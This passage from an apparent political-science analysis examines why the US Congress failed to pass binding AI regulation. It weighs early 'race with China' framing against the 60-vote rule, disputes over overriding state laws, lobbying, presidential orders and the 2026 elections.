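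The paper uses these cases to identify four things that can set off a partisan fight: how legislators define the problem, what policy tool they choose, who testifies, and which existing policy area the bill falls into. It calls deliberately choosing a friendlier area "subsystem shopping". Colorado's face recognition bill did better partly because it covered schools as well as the police. Hawley and Blumenthal's choice of the Energy Department seems to be an example of subsystem shopping in Congress.

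The study suggests that frames matter, but gives little support to the claim that an early innovation frame held legislators back. Most respondents put the risks first but still preferred different tools. The study also suggests that much of the agreement on mild rules may have been a "pseudo-consensus". Democrats accepted notice and consent as a first step, while some Republicans may have accepted them to avoid anything stronger. Congress's voluntary NIST framework fits that description well.

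State laws are a limited guide to Congress. Colorado Democrats passed the 2021 insurance law without Republican votes. Most bills in the US Senate need 60 votes, so a majority party can seldom do the same, and mild measures that both parties accept have a much greater advantage. State legislators are also not responsible for defence or trade, which makes rivalry with China less useful as an argument. The study covers only laws that passed, as its authors acknowledge, so it cannot show which frames caused bills to fail. That is the main question about Congress, where most AI bills fail. The evidence also ends in 2022, before ChatGPT had made AI an issue for voters.

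### Other reasons binding rules failed

Party control, the simplest rival explanation, explains the timing of hearings and some of the refusals to hold votes, but not why Congress failed for ten years to pass a law requiring developers to test general-purpose models. Johnson decides which bills the House votes on, and he said companies could regulate themselves. But of the five Congresses between 2017 and 2026, Republicans controlled both chambers in two, Democrats controlled both in one, and the parties shared control in the other two, and none passed such a law. Each party is also divided internally, as Touchberry (2026) points out in *Congress faces AI test as debate explodes over industry regulation*, although Democrats generally favour stricter rules.

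Congress's failure to pass a national privacy law is a more serious problem for the claim. In July 2022 the House Energy and Commerce Committee approved a privacy bill 53 to 2. It would have required large companies to assess whether their algorithms discriminated, a duty similar to the one Whittaker had asked for in 2019. The bill never reached the House floor, mainly because California's leaders did not want a weaker federal law to override their own, and Cantwell opposed it in the Senate. A second attempt failed in June 2024, when the committee cancelled its vote.

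Early AI framing cannot explain why the privacy bills failed, because nobody had presented privacy chiefly as a race with China. The dispute over state laws is a better explanation, and it has since blocked agreement on the FRONTIER Act as well. Many Democrats reject that bill because it would override state laws, while companies and many Republicans see little point in a federal law that leaves those laws in place. This dispute and the 60-vote requirement explain more of the record than the language of 2016 does. The early frames still matter because they offer a respectable reason to refuse a vote, but if nobody had ever called AI a race, Johnson could have objected to the cost of rules or the harm to start-ups instead.

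Lobbying by AI companies grew too late to explain why the early bills failed. OpenAI reported spending $260,000 on federal lobbying in 2023 and $1.76 million in 2024. In August 2025 investors and executives, including Greg Brockman, launched a political fund with more than $100 million in commitments to support candidates who favoured light national rules. The privacy bill and the first bills on biased algorithms had failed before this money arrived, though older technology companies were already lobbying hard on privacy. Lobbying also failed to save the moratorium. It is better at preventing votes than at winning them, so it is a plausible reason why the bills of 2025 and 2026 stalled.

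Presidents have also acted where Congress might have legislated. In October 2023 Joe Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government, which reduced the pressure for a statute, and Trump was later able to cancel the order without Congress. In December 2025, after Congress had again declined to override state AI laws, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge them in court. Hawley told Roll Call that the administration was already doing some of the testing in his bill "informally", and that he wanted to make it permanent. Trump's opposition may be the best single explanation for why Congress did not do more in 2025 and 2026, though it cannot explain the years when Biden would have signed a bill. Trump wrote in September 2026 that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, and few Republican leaders wanted to contradict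 him.

The incidents of summer 2026 most directly tested the claim that early framing limited later laws, because they changed how members described AI almost immediately. If the old framing had been the obstacle, bills should have advanced once it changed. Members introduced several new bills and revived older ones, but leaders did not bring them to a vote. Solender notes that crises have often preceded bipartisan laws, such as the infrastructure act and the gun law that followed the pandemic and the attack on the Capitol. Those laws took many months, and the House left in September 2026 for a six-week recess, so a few months without a law is weak evidence either way.

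The new Congress will have more time. Democrats will take control of both chambers, and gain subpoena power, on 3 January 2027 (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026, *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*). The Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI's Worst Harms* (2026) reports that the party thinks AI's rapid growth requires action. Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, who is challenging Schumer for the Senate leadership, has promised mandatory independent evaluation of leading companies and liability for developers (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*). Hickenlooper thought Democrats could hold as many as 56 Senate seats. With 56, they would need four Republican votes to pass most bills and at least 11 to override a Trump veto.
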